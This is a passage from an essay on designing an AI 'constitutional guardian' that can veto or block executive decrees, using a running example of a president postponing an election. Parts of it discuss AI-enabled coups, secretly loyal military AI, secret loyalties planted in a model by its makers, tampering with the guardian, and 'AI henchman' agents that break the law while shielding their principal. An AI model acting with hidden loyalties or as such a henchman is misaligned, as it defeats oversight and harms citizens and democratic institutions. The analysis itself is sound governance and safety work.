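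The threshold can vary with the ruling. When the guardian strikes down an ordinary law on taxes or schools, a lower threshold seems defensible if the override expires, because the members who passed the law will soon face the voters. Three-fifths would make a party like the president's persuade at least ten others. When a ruling affects who holds power or how long they keep it, two-thirds of all seats is the least a designer should accept, and even that is too low in a country with an electoral system like Hungary's. A designer could also raise the required majority each time an override is renewed.

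### Elections, second votes and referendums

Another option is to require a delay instead of a larger majority. Sweden's parliament usually amends the constitution by passing the same text twice, by a simple majority each time, with a general election in between. An override could work the same way. The governing party would need no opposition votes, but it would have to campaign on its decision to set the ruling aside.

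Requiring an intervening election works well against the decree, because the president couldn't complete the override without first holding the election that the ruling requires. For other rulings the wait is a problem, since a mistaken block on flood repairs could last for years. An intervening election would also be useless in the wartime example, where the country needs to postpone an election at once, so election dates would still need an exception like Canada's.

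A second vote a few weeks after the first is much easier to arrange. The wait gives lawyers time to find errors and nervous members a chance to change their minds. But the same 170 people can vote the same way twice, so the delay adds little protection when party discipline is strong.

A referendum answers the objection about unelected guardians most directly, and it avoids the distortion that arises when parties' shares of seats don't match their shares of the vote. But governments often choose the date and wording, and may dominate the broadcasters. A public vote can even help an executive weaken the checks on its power, as Turkey's did in 2010. A referendum would make no sense in the case of the postponed election, because a country able to hold a vote on the delay could hold the election itself.

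### Whether legislators can judge a ruling

Rost's doubt about whether people could oversee a far more capable AI also applies to legislators, who already struggle with human courts' rulings. The Bill 21 judgment has 955 paragraphs and, by Double Aspect's estimate, well over 110,000 words. Within a day or so, constitutional lawyers disagreed about what it had decided on declarations. Few politicians will read a ruling that long before a vote, which is another reason to keep the guardian's rulings short.

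How much legislators must understand about a ruling depends on why they are voting to override it. If they claim that the guardian has misread the constitution, they need to follow its reasoning well enough to find the mistake. If they accept that the law breaches a right but want to keep it anyway, as Canada's notwithstanding clause allows, they need to know what the breach is and whom it affects, which politicians are used to working out. Most members will follow their party in either case, and a party that wants to keep a law despite the breach can easily claim that the guardian misread the constitution.

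A designer could separate the two by requiring a party that says the guardian is mistaken to first get a short opinion from a human court. If the court agreed, three-fifths of the legislature could set the ruling aside. Otherwise, the override would need two-thirds. In the wartime example, the judges could read the clause on delays in an afternoon, and the legislature could vote the same evening. The president in the other example would need a court willing to call the pretext an emergency, and then only ten more votes. If presidents can choose the judges, as Turkey's could after 2010, the lower threshold would make it easier for them to override sound rulings, and requiring two-thirds every time would be safer.

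## Setting how long a veto lasts

A legislature needs days or weeks to reach an override vote, and a human court needs time to hear the government. A time-limited veto covers the gap. It blocks the decree at once but ends on a fixed date unless a human body extends it, so the guardian has legal force only briefly and people make the lasting decision. In the running example, a 30-day veto would work like this:

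1. The guardian publishes its finding that the decree breaches the term limit, with the proof that the constitution requires.
2. From that hour the decree has no legal force, and the original election date stands again.
3. The guardian notifies a human court, the legislature, the government and every official whose work the pause affects.
4. The court hears the government and then either annuls the decree or lifts the veto.
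5. If the court has not decided by day 30, a default rule applies. Either the veto lapses and the decree revives, or the veto continues until the court rules.

Someone still has to carry out the 30-day pause. Software could do part of this, for instance by blocking pay for troops sent to close polling stations. That part of the veto would then take effect without officials' help, so anyone who seized control of the guardian could freeze government payments for a month.

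Relying on human officials avoids that risk, but they have to know what the pause requires of them. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court Act (1951) lets the judges specify who must carry out a decision and how. A guardian's order could likewise name the police commander, a substitute, and the orders that both must refuse.

### The House of Lords

The House of Lords, Britain's unelected upper chamber, has had a time-limited veto for more than a century. It could once block bills outright. After it blocked the budget of 1909, the Parliament Act 1911 reduced this power to a delay of up to two years, and a second Act in 1949 cut the delay to about one year.

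The Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024) explains the procedure. If the Lords reject a bill, the elected House of Commons can pass the same bill again in the next parliamentary session. At least a year must separate the Commons' first main vote on the bill from its final vote in the second session, and the Lords must receive the bill at least a month before each session ends. In practice this delays a bill by at least 13 months. The Speaker of the Commons then certifies that the bill has met the conditions, and it becomes law without the Lords' consent.

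Only seven bills have become law this way since 1911, but the procedure also influences how the Lords treat other bills. The Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts* notes that the Lords see little point in defeating a government bill that can come back a year later. On three other occasions they accepted a bill once the Commons had reintroduced it. Nobody can reliably count how often they gave way before a bill had to be reintroduced.

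The delay helps whoever prefers the existing law, because that law stays in force in the meantime. It is most powerful late in a government's term, when there may be less than 13 months left.

The official purpose of the Lords' power to delay bills is to make the Commons think again. In 2025 the Commons passed, by 23 votes, a bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales. Members of the Lords tabled hundreds of amendments, and the bill ran out of time (Macdonald, 2026, *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*). In September 2026 the Commons voted on an almost identical bill and rejected it by 286 to 270 (Associated Press, 2026, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England and*).

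Some members did reconsider. Janet Daby, who switched sides, said she had not been entirely comfortable with her earlier vote. But Nugent (2026), in *UK End of Life Bill falls*, points out that the biggest change was the rise in Labour members who did not vote, from around twenty to more than fifty. The delay may have worn down the bill's supporters more than it persuaded them.

A 13-month veto would be a very strong power for a guardian. It would usefully outlast the president's 12-month postponement, but a mistaken veto of that length could delay flood repairs for more than a year.

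### Restraining orders

American judges work with much shorter periods. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies*, lets a judge issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The applicant must show that immediate and irreparable injury would occur before the other side could respond. The order lasts at most 14 days, though the judge can extend it for a similar period by recording a good reason.

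This delay helps the applicant, so the rule puts most of the burden on them. The first hearing takes priority over nearly everything else, and if the applicant doesn't pursue the case there, the judge must dissolve the order. Private applicants must also provide security to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. The other side can ask the judge to end the order by giving two days' notice.

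A guardian's veto resembles a restraining order because it takes effect before the government has answered, which is a good reason to keep the veto short and let the government challenge it within days. The guardian has no money to put up as security, but the state could set aside a fund to compensate people for losses caused by a mistaken veto.

Germany allows longer pauses. A preliminary injunction from its Constitutional Court lasts six months, and the judges can renew it only by a two-thirds vote. If the government or another party protests, the court must hold a hearing within two weeks of receiving the reasons, but the injunction normally stays in force meanwhile.

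### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed putting the time limit on the government's emergency powers. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of September 11, he argued that a president should be able to act alone only until the legislature can meet, perhaps a week. The emergency would then lapse unless the legislature renewed it about every two months, by a larger majority each time. The table applies this to the running example, with each majority calculated as a share of all 300 seats.

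| Period | Majority required | Votes needed | Extra votes the president's party needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | None | 0 | 0 |
| Next two months | More than half | 151 | 0 |
| Two months after that | 60% | 180 | 10 |
| Two months after that | 70% | 210 | 40 |
| Each further two months | 80% | 240 | 70 |

The party could keep the emergency going by itself for about nine weeks. To extend it to twelve months, the president would have to win six votes, the last three with 240 members in favour. At first, the delay before a vote lets the president respond to an attack at once. As the months pass, a smaller and smaller minority can end the emergency. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which a simple majority of the National Assembly can extend an emergency once and any later extension needs 60 percent.

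France's experience suggests that requiring rising majorities can stop a president whom the opposition distrusts, but does much less when most politicians share the president's fears. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the government declared an emergency for 12 days, and parliament kept extending it until November 2017. The 577-seat National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6, and another, after the Nice attack of July 2016, by 489 to 26. Both votes would have met even Ackerman's 80 percent requirement.

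If the legislature had to vote to extend the guardian's veto, the president's 170 members could end it by voting no. A human court should therefore decide whether the veto continues, and the emergency decree should lapse unless it wins growing support in the legislature.

### If the court misses the deadline

The default rule determines who gains when the court is late. Suppose the guardian issues 100 vetoes, 90 justified and 10 mistaken. The court misses its 30-day deadline in 20 percent of each kind and decides the rest correctly. It is then late in 18 justified cases and 2 mistaken ones.

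- If vetoes lapse, 18 unlawful acts go ahead.
- If vetoes continue, 2 lawful acts stay blocked.

Let *B* again be the benefit of stopping a breach and *C* the harm of blocking a lawful act. Continuing is better in this example if 18 × *B* is greater than 2 × *C*, that is, if blocking a lawful act does less than nine times as much harm as allowing an unlawful one. The general test is the same as for binding rulings, *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*), except that *p* is now the share of vetoes that are justified. The 20 percent rate cancels out because it is the same for justified and unjustified vetoes. The next table keeps that rate and changes the guardian's accuracy. Its second and fourth rows use the shares of correct rulings from the earlier example of 1,000 decrees.

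| Justified vetoes out of 100 | Unlawful acts that go ahead if vetoes lapse | Lawful acts that stay blocked if vetoes continue | Continuing is better if *C* is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18 | 2 | 9 × *B* |
| 80 | 16 | 4 | 4 × *B* |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | *B* |
| 28 | 5.6 | 14.4 | 0.39 × *B* |

The least accurate guardian's vetoes should usually lapse. A designer might still let a veto on postponing an election continue, because allowing an unconstitutional delay could do far more harm than blocking a lawful one.

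Nobody knows *p* for a real guardian, but German judges can decide on injunctions without such an estimate. The Federal Constitutional Court's public guide, *Preliminary injunctions*, says that the court generally doesn't consider who is likely to win the case. It compares the harm of refusing an injunction to someone who later wins with the harm of granting one to someone who later loses. In the formula's terms, this means setting *p* at one half and checking only whether *B* is larger than *C*. The court refuses injunctions in clearly unfounded cases without weighing these harms. The procedure is meant to prevent irreversible situations, so it suits a new guardian with no record.

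The calculation assumes that the default rule doesn't affect how often the court is late. In practice, a government that benefits from a missed deadline will try to cause one. If vetoes lapse and the government raises the share of late decisions to 50 percent in cases where the veto was justified, 45 unlawful acts go ahead instead of 18. If vetoes continue, the government benefits from a quick ruling. Its opponents might stall, but even if they made the court late in half of the cases where the veto was mistaken, only 5 lawful acts would stay blocked. The government is also better placed to slow the court, since it holds the documents and often influences the court's budget and appointments.

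A longer deadline is another way to reduce the number of late decisions. Suppose that 60 days would cut the share of late decisions from 20 percent to 5. If vetoes lapse, 4.5 unlawful acts then go ahead instead of 18. But if the court uses the full 60 days, each of the 10 mistaken vetoes blocks a lawful act for 30 days longer, or 300 days in total. That is about 22 extra days of wrongful blocking for each additional unlawful act stopped. This much delay is reasonable if the vetoed act is postponing an election, but probably not if it is repairing flood damage.

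### Ways around the time limit

Four of the failures in this table come from the government and one from the guardian.

| Failure | Sign of it | Rule against it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting out the clock | The government keeps asking for more time, mostly in cases it seems likely to lose | The 30 days stop running, with the veto in force, while the government owes the court an answer |
| Reissuing the decree | A new decree has the same effect under a new number | The existing veto covers it unless the government shows new facts |
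| Starving the court of judges | Seats stay empty and hearings fail for lack of a quorum | Judges stay until successors arrive, and a small panel can act |
| Acting before the pause begins | Officials carry out a decree before or within hours of its publication | Decrees that are hard to undo take effect only after a waiting period |
| The guardian renewing its own veto | A second veto repeats the grounds of the first | Only a human court can extend a veto |

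The rule on reissued decrees has a partial model in Germany, where anyone who has failed to get a political party banned can apply again only with new facts. In Britain, by contrast, the Commons can override the Lords by passing an identical bill again. That works because an elected chamber does it in public after a year's wait, whereas a president can sign a new decree every day.

Somebody has to decide whether a new decree has the same effect as the vetoed one. The president could change twelve months to eleven and cite a flood instead of a war. The guardian could extend the existing veto to the new decree for a few days, without restarting the 30 days, while the court checks whether the flood is real.

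A court can miss deadlines because it has too few judges. Each of the German court's two panels, called Senates, has eight judges and needs six present, so three absences can stop it from ruling. If that happens in an urgent case, the presiding judge draws lots to bring in judges from the other Senate. Three judges can also issue an injunction on their own if they all agree, but it lasts only a month unless the Senate confirms it. Judges whose terms have ended stay until a successor arrives.

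These protections were in an ordinary statute, which a simple majority could change. In December 2024 the lower house voted to write the court's basic structure into the constitution, out of concern that far-right parties might try to weaken the court, according to Reuters' *German lawmakers back reform to shield top court from political influence* (2024). The reform also protects the rule that judges stay until replaced and prevents a minority in either chamber from blocking appointments, as DW reported. Without the second provision, the first would let a party that likes the current judges keep them in office by refusing to elect new ones.

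It is harder to stop officials from acting before the pause begins. On 15 March 2025 the US judge James Boasberg issued a restraining order against sending groups of Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador. Litman (2026) writes in *Crucial Hearing on Team Trump's Contempt for the Rule of Law* that Boasberg ordered two planeloads of men returned, and that hours later the administration handed them to a Salvadoran prison. Litman, a former Justice Department official, signed a brief supporting the judge's inquiry into what happened. The prison held more than 100 men for about four months. The order was in force on the night of the flights, but the Supreme Court set it aside three weeks later because the men's lawyers had sued in the wrong court.

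Lederman argues that senior Justice Department officials had plotted to disable judicial review (*Chief Judge Boasberg's Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove*, 2026). The department calls Boasberg's contempt inquiry "unlawful, unnecessary and futile" (Associated Press, *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe over Trump administration deportation*, 2026). In April 2026, an appeals panel ordered him to end it. The full appeals court heard the case in September, and most of its judges seemed inclined to let the inquiry continue (News From The States, *Appeals court poised to allow contempt probe of DHS deportation flights to*, 2026). Eighteen months after the deportation flights, the courts had still not settled whether Boasberg could investigate.

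Punishment that slow is unlikely to deter an official who has one night to act. A 72-hour wait between a decree's publication and its taking effect would give the guardian time to read the decree and officials time to receive the guardian's order. The wait would matter even more if the government used AI that worked faster than any court. But an evacuation before a hurricane can't be delayed three days, so the rule should cover only listed acts, such as deporting people or changing an election date. It should also cover preparations for those acts, because otherwise the president could have the printed ballots destroyed the night before signing the decree.

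The history of American emergencies shows why the guardian must not renew its own veto. In 1973 a Senate committee found four national emergencies still in force, the oldest from 1933, as the Cato Institute recounts. Congress responded in 1976 with a law that ends an emergency after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents renewed the emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, every year for more than four decades. An expiry date does little when the person who holds the power can also extend it. Software could renew a veto with even less effort, so a second veto against the same act should need both new facts and a human court's permission.

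### Emergencies and elections

Under the Parliament Act, the Lords can delay a bill for one month if it deals only with taxes or spending, and for about 13 months in most other cases. They keep an absolute veto over any bill that would extend a Parliament beyond five years. This order is sensible because a government soon runs into trouble without money, whereas members who vote to postpone an election are extending their own time in power.

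A guardian's designer could set the length of a veto by comparing the harm from each kind of mistake. Wrongly blocking a curfew during an epidemic may cause deaths each day the pause lasts, while wrongly allowing one takes away some freedom until the court lifts the curfew. A pause of about three days that lapses without a decision seems right for such measures, but not for deportations or other emergency measures that nobody can undo.

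For elections, the time left before the vote matters more than the length of the veto. Suppose the president issues the decree 60 days before the vote, and the electoral commission needs 45 days to print and deliver the ballots. If the commission stops work during a 30-day veto and the court then annuls the decree, only 30 days remain and the election will still be late. The commission should therefore keep preparing throughout the veto, which should last until the court rules or the polls close. If the court upholds the decree, the country will have wasted some money on paper and wages.

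Any decree that moves an election should get the longer veto, whatever reason the president gives for it. The president will say that it is an emergency measure and should get the shorter veto, so the constitution should classify decrees by what they do. In a real war, three judges could lift the veto in an afternoon. If neither they nor the legislature could meet, the veto would stand, and the electoral commission would have to choose between opening the polls under bombardment and disobeying the guardian.

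## Testing the design against an executive that wants more power

So far, the president in the running example has also needed people to carry out orders. Someone at the treasury had to hold back the election money, and a police commander had to send officers to close polling stations. If AI systems take over that work, the president can postpone the election without anyone's cooperation, while the guardian still needs officials to carry out its ruling.

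### An executive that no longer needs its staff

Suppose that postponing the election takes the work of 20 people, any of whom could stop it, and that each has only a 5 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is

0.95²⁰ = 36 percent.

Suppose a president's order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, each with an independent 95 percent chance of complying, and a single refusal stops it. The order has a 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, chance of going through. If obedient software replaces 17 of the officials, the chance rises to 0.95³, or 86 percent. If it replaces all 20, the order always goes through. The numbers are invented, and one clerk's refusal rarely stops a president, but automation helps the president in this example even though the remaining officials are as willing to refuse as before.

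Human officials may refuse an unlawful order because the law protects their jobs if they refuse, because a later president could prosecute them for obeying, or because they think the order is wrong. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by a group of legal scholars, argues that none of these reasons applies to AI systems by default. It adds that these systems won't leak scandals to the press and may finish an unlawful operation before any court can intervene.

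In American law, the theory of the unitary executive holds that the president should control everything the executive branch does. That was never practical, because the branch has nearly 3 million employees. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes how AI could change this. A model trained on a president's speeches and orders could act as a "cognitive proxy", checking every memo and permit against the president's likely wishes, even on subjects the president has never thought about. The paper's real example is far more limited. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office led by Elon Musk, used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email that offered them deferred resignation.

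Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, suggests that a slow and divided bureaucracy may protect against tyranny. It also obstructs presidents carrying out lawful policies that people voted for, and the Lawfare scholars accept that removing some of that friction has real benefits. A guardian could in principle work better, since it would stop only unlawful acts, but its rulings would have to reach the machines.

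The danger is greatest in the armed forces. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators have always depended on soldiers and civil servants, and that AI could end this by giving one person a workforce loyal to nobody else. That person wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. Tom Davidson, one of the report's three authors, puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at around 10 percent, but calls the number "very made up" (Filan, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*). Nobody has observed such a coup, so these arguments rest on history and on what AI may soon be able to do.

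One response is to reserve certain jobs for people. Forethought tentatively suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could deal with an insurrection at home. A constitution could likewise require human staff at the electoral commission, in police command, and in the treasury offices that approve election money. The president might keep those staff but bypass them, so the rule would have to void any order that did not go through them.

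### Government AI that follows the law

Another response is to build government AI that refuses illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents that serve their principal, the person or body they work for, only within the law. It contrasts them with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would get its principal into trouble.

Court orders do little to restrain an AI henchman. A judge can order the president to stop an AI system from doing something illegal, but a henchman will do it anyway if it can shield the president from punishment. Personal liability gives a human treasury chief a reason to resist the president, but it doesn't work on software. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the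 prisoner could sue a human warden. If the warden were an AI system, there might be nobody to sue, because the system isn't a legal person, the medical staff were deceived, and the state may have immunity.

A law-following agent needs a way to decide what the law requires. If it relies on its own reading, it may reach conclusions that no court would accept. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but many legal questions about the executive never come before a court. A guardian could rule on those questions, so the treasury's software would not have to interpret the emergency clause itself. The president might respond with a rival interpretation. American presidents can issue readings of the law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI agents that would sometimes refuse to follow those readings.

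A narrower question in the Lawfare agenda is whether executive-branch AI can be designed to comply automatically with court orders. This should be easier than following the law in general, since a judge has already interpreted the law. Human officials' record of obeying court orders gives some idea of what automatic compliance would change. *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) reports on an Associated Press review of the second Trump administration's first 15 months. Judges found that the government had violated their orders in at least 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of the lawsuits in which a court had blocked its actions. Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31. In 15 of the 31, a higher court allowed the policy, limited what the judge could do about the violation, or both.

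Automatic compliance would probably have ended much of this defiance. It would also have enforced some orders that higher courts later narrowed. That doesn't justify letting officials ignore judges, because they normally have to obey an order until a court lifts it. But a mistaken order does more harm when every machine in the government carries it out within a second.

Some of the disputes were about what an order required, so software that complied automatically would have had to apply one side's reading. Judge William Smith barred the government from making disaster relief for states depend on their cooperation with its immigration policy. Officials kept the condition on some grants but said it would apply only if a higher court overturned the order. Smith called this "ham-handed" and found that they were flouting the order. In another case, a judge stopped the Education Department from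 ending grants for school mental health staff, and the department then limited the initial funding to six months. Sixteen states called this a way around the order, while the department said the order did not forbid it.

### The drawbacks of AI loyal to the law

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, objected that a country can follow its laws too closely. The American colonies broke away from Britain illegally, and the US Constitution mentions an army and a navy but no air force. Davidson conceded that AI loyal to today's law might lock in more than people want, even if the law leaves ways to change it.

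An automated army may have no neutral setting. If California illegally declared independence with the support of most Americans, the army would have to support one side or stand by. Its designers would have made that choice in advance, perhaps without realizing it, whereas today people would make it during the crisis. Davidson would consider telling the AI to predict what Supreme Court judges would decide if they were acting in good faith. The good-faith condition matters because an AI that followed the judges' actual wishes would help them if they attempted a coup.

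Forethought makes a similar point about any committee with the power to interpret the rules for AI. Soldiers today would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the right to govern, which limits the court's power. Superhuman AI trained to defer completely to the committee would remove that limit. The same objection applies to a guardian. If every government system obeyed its rulings, it could declare that only it may appoint ministers, and those systems would carry this out.

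### Letting machines refuse but not enforce

A middle option is to have machines stop helping with anything the guardian rules against, and to leave all other enforcement to human officials. Once the guardian rules against the president's decree, the treasury's AI stops processing pay for troops sent to close polling stations, and police drones reject orders to help those troops. Only officials can open a polling station or arrest a minister, and they may refuse to.

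This makes the president depend on people again. If the software stops helping, the president needs 20 willing people, and the chance of success in the earlier example falls from 86 back to 36 percent. In the wartime example, where the guardian has misread the constitution, the electoral commission's staff could still postpone the vote by telephone and keep the doors shut, which is a large advantage over a self-executing ruling.

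A refusal to help is still partly a self-executing veto, because the machines stop without any human act. Its strength depends on whether people can do the work without them. If the police still have enough officers and vans, the president can have the order carried out with some inconvenience, but if the government dismissed its drivers and clerks years ago, the refusal blocks the order completely. Designers could measure this with a yearly drill in which officials run an essential service without AI.

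Refusing is also harder to distinguish from enforcing when a machine already does something useful. Suppose the treasury's software releases election money on a set date under the ordinary election law. If the software disregards the decree and releases the money, it helps the election take place. If it waits until people settle the dispute, the president gets the delay. The constitution would have to specify which response counts as refusal. Releasing the money seems better, because the software would only be following the law in force before the decree.

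Refusal also can't stop systems that ignore the rule. Davidson told Filan that a coup could succeed if 10 percent of military AI were secretly loyal to the coup's leader and the other 90 percent responded to a constitutional crisis by doing nothing. Somebody would then have to act against the loyal 10 percent. Leaving this to people keeps them in control, but they may not be able to defeat the machines.

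Mistakes are harder to contain with AI agents than with human officials, because AI agents could all refuse on one signal. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge might change the law for every AI agent at once, and suggest that three judges chosen at random from around the country should hear such disputes first. A guardian's stop order could likewise lapse after 72 hours unless such a panel confirmed it. The order should also cover only listed acts and need the kind of proof that an evidence gate requires. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), reporting on a later workshop in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, give the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to fire on a lawful target and leaves soldiers exposed. Stop orders that affect forces in combat should therefore need the judges' approval before they take effect.

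### Controlling the guardian instead of defying it

A president who can alter the guardian or switch it off can prevent unfavorable rulings and so never has to defy one. Local governments in China did a simple version of this when they turned off Zero Trust, the software that was checking their staff.

The first point of control is the model. AI companies publish documents, often called constitutions, that set out the values their models should have. Company employees write most of the text, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Governments may also try to influence it. A company's leaders could also give a model a secret loyalty that makes it approve, for example, any decree containing a certain phrase. The model could still pass every ordinary test, so Forethought recommends that independent auditors see the training data, the model's internal workings and, ideally, the code.

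The government could also put pressure on the supplier. Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* notes that Anthropic sued in March 2026 over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic called unlawful retaliation. Anthropic wasn't supplying a constitutional guardian, but a company that did would be in a similar position. The president could threaten its other contracts, and the president's lawyers could fairly ask why a private company should be able to change the country's constitutional reviewer.

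Using two AI suppliers would help with both problems. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a military robot while another's could shut it down. A guardian could likewise use models from two companies to review each decree, with disagreements going to a human court. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* warns against one company's product becoming dominant throughout the judiciary. If judges checked the guardian's rulings with the same model the guardian uses, they might repeat its mistakes.

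Whoever runs the guardian's data centre can cut the power, and whoever holds the administrator's password can do damage that is harder to notice. Access to government computers can quickly become a constitutional question, as it did with the US Treasury's payment system. In February 2025, after a group of states sued over DOGE's access, a judge ordered that only career employees could use the system. The Justice Department called this a "remarkable intrusion" and objected that it shut out the Treasury Secretary (Roll Call's *Trump administration pans judge's order limiting Treasury system access* (2025)). An elected government has a serious claim to control its own payment systems, but a much weaker claim to control the computers of a body that reviews it. A guardian should therefore run on machines in at least two places, under the courts or another body outside the executive, with its budget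 fixed in advance.

A president could also keep cases away from the guardian by issuing secret decrees or, more easily in an automated government, by changing the instructions given to AI agents. These might be the agents that run the electoral commission's website and order its paper. A guardian that read only the official gazette would miss such changes. The constitution would have to treat instructions to government AI as official acts and require agencies to log them. Forethought recommends comprehensive logs of government AI use and automatic alerts to oversight bodies, and points out that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people because they leave records of their work. Citizens should also be able to bring cases, since the logs could be false.

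Rulings must also reach the officials who have to carry them out. When a US judge ruled in favour of the law firm Jenner & Block, agency heads learned of it through a letter from the attorney general and the White House budget director that attacked the judge as unelected (PBS's *DOJ suggests U.S. agencies free to disregard judge's order*). A guardian should notify each of these officials directly. Each notice should carry a digital signature, a code that lets the recipient confirm who sent it, so that the president can't forge rulings.

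Updates are the least noticeable way for an executive to tamper with the guardian. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the model straight after training and storing it in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if anyone altered the model, so regular checks would reveal tampering. But it can't show that the original model was honest. The guardian's instructions and database of laws need fingerprints too, since someone could leave the model untouched and delete the term limit from the text it consults.

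Even a trustworthy guardian needs updates when the constitution changes or someone finds a security flaw. Before an update takes effect, the operators could run the old and new versions on the same few thousand past cases and publish every ruling that changes. People would then notice if the new version allowed longer presidential terms. The old version should stay in service until the courts and the legislature have both approved the new one. An urgent security patch can't wait that long, so it might need quick approval from one judge and a full review afterwards.

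Finally, an outage shouldn't count as approval. The guardian could publish a signed message every hour. If the messages stopped, a human court would take over its cases, and any decree on elections or terms of office would wait until that court had reviewed it. Other decrees would go ahead, because otherwise anyone who knocked the guardian offline could stop the government from issuing decrees.

### Sixty days under four designs

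This test uses the earlier timetable, in which the president issues the decree 60 days before the election and the ballots take 45 days, so printing must start by day 15. The guardian is honest and correctly finds within an hour that the decree breaches the term limit. People still staff the government.

If the guardian can only issue a declaration, the decree remains valid law, so the commission stops work on day 1. The commission, the treasury and the police could still agree to ignore the decree, but they have only two weeks. The president spends those weeks questioning the guardian's motives and dismisses the first official who speaks up. By day 15 nobody has ordered ballot paper, so the election can't be held on its original date.

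**Independent executing officials.** The guardian's ruling cancels the decree as soon as it is posted. The commission, treasury and police each have an official whom the president can't dismiss and who has three days to carry out the ruling or refuse in writing. If that official doesn't carry it out, a substitute has three more days. By day 6 everyone has answered, which leaves nine days before printing must start. With the probabilities used earlier for six such officials, the election goes ahead about three times in four. Otherwise, the officials who refused have published their reasons, and a court has nine days to reject those reasons.

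A time-limited veto with override suspends the decree on day 0, and the commission should keep printing ballots. On day 2 the president's party calls an override vote and gets 170 of the 200 votes it needs. The government asks the court for more time, but the veto on an election decree continues until the court rules or the polls close. By day 30 the president has lost every legal argument. But if ordinary officials carry out the veto, the president can dismiss the head of the commission on day 4 and appoint someone who stops the presses, which leaves the election without ballots even though the decree has no legal force.

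Under a self-executing veto, software releases the election money and sends the ballots to automated presses within minutes. Police robots reject the order to close polling stations. The ballots are ready well before day 60, whatever the president tells the commission, and voters choose a new president on time.

### How the designs fail

The table compares these designs when something goes wrong. As in the 60-day example, ordinary officials carry out the time-limited veto.

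| Test | Declaration only | Independent officials | Time-limited veto with override | Self-executing veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president defies a correct ruling | The president usually wins | The election probably goes ahead | The president loses in law but may win in practice | The election goes ahead |
| The ruling is mistaken | Little direct harm | Officials can hold back | A court or 200 members can lift it | It takes full effect at once |
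| The president controls the officials | The decree succeeds | One fully captured step can stop the election | Officials can ignore the veto | No effect, unless they run the guardian's machines |
| The executive is automated | The finding comes after the act | Officials must undo what software has done | It works only if government AI obeys the pause | It can match the executive's speed |
| Someone has tampered with the guardian | The public gets false advice | Officials can refuse a false ruling | A false veto can be lifted or expire | The tamperer controls money and police |

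Substitutes matter most when the president controls one of the officials. Suppose the president controls the head of the commission, who then has a 10 percent chance of carrying out a correct ruling, but the substitute is independent. The chance that all three steps happen falls from 75 to about 60 percent. If the president also controls the substitute, and the two always make the same choice, the chance falls to 8 percent.

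An automated executive shortens the 60 days to an afternoon. AI agents could cancel the paper order, end the leases on polling stations and send every voter a notice of the new date before the guardian's officials had read the ruling. Reversing these steps takes much longer than refusing to carry them out. The 72-hour wait before such a decree takes effect is mostly a convenience when the officials are human, but it is essential when the executive is automated, and the government's AI has to respect it.

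All four designs fail if the tampered guardian quietly approves the decree, because officials then have no ruling to carry out and no veto to trigger. The approval might be worse than having no guardian, since officials who were ready to resist would see a formal finding that the president was right. Only a separate route to a human court helps, which is a strong reason to let citizens challenge a decree the guardian has approved.

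### The best case for each design

A guardian with no record should start by issuing only declarations, without legal force. Its mistakes then cancel no laws, and people can compare its findings with those of human courts for several years before giving it more power. Someone who tampers with the guardian also gains less. In a country whose courts can already annul a decree within days, declarations may be all a guardian needs to issue, because the judges would supply the legal force.

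Independent officials are the best protection against the combination of a mistaken guardian and a power-seeking president. They can read the wartime clause and refuse to open the polls, and in the other example they can order ballots after the president has told them not to. This requires enough people who will use their own judgment under pressure, and laws that keep them in office. The arrangement loses much of its value if those people supervise software that someone else controls.

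The time-limited veto is most useful against acts that nobody can reverse. It gives a court time to hear both sides, and elected members can override a ruling that is plainly wrong. For a government that people still run, combining the veto with independent officials, who could keep the presses running while the court decided, looks better than using either alone. If software runs the treasury and the police, the combination also needs a rule that machines stop helping with any act the guardian has blocked.

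The case for a self-executing veto gets stronger as the government automates. Once machines guard the polling stations, they will enforce somebody's decision, and if only human officials can carry out the guardian's rulings, the machines may carry out only the president's orders. A president who knew that a decree could never take effect might not issue it. The power could also be limited to software that releases the election money on the date fixed by law and ignores any instruction to delay it. A mistake would then waste money on an election that didn't happen, and people would still decide whether to open the polling stations.

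That narrow version is hard to object to, but it protects only the money. To protect the polling stations as well, the guardian would need command of the police robots, and anyone who took control of the guardian could use the robots to keep voters out.
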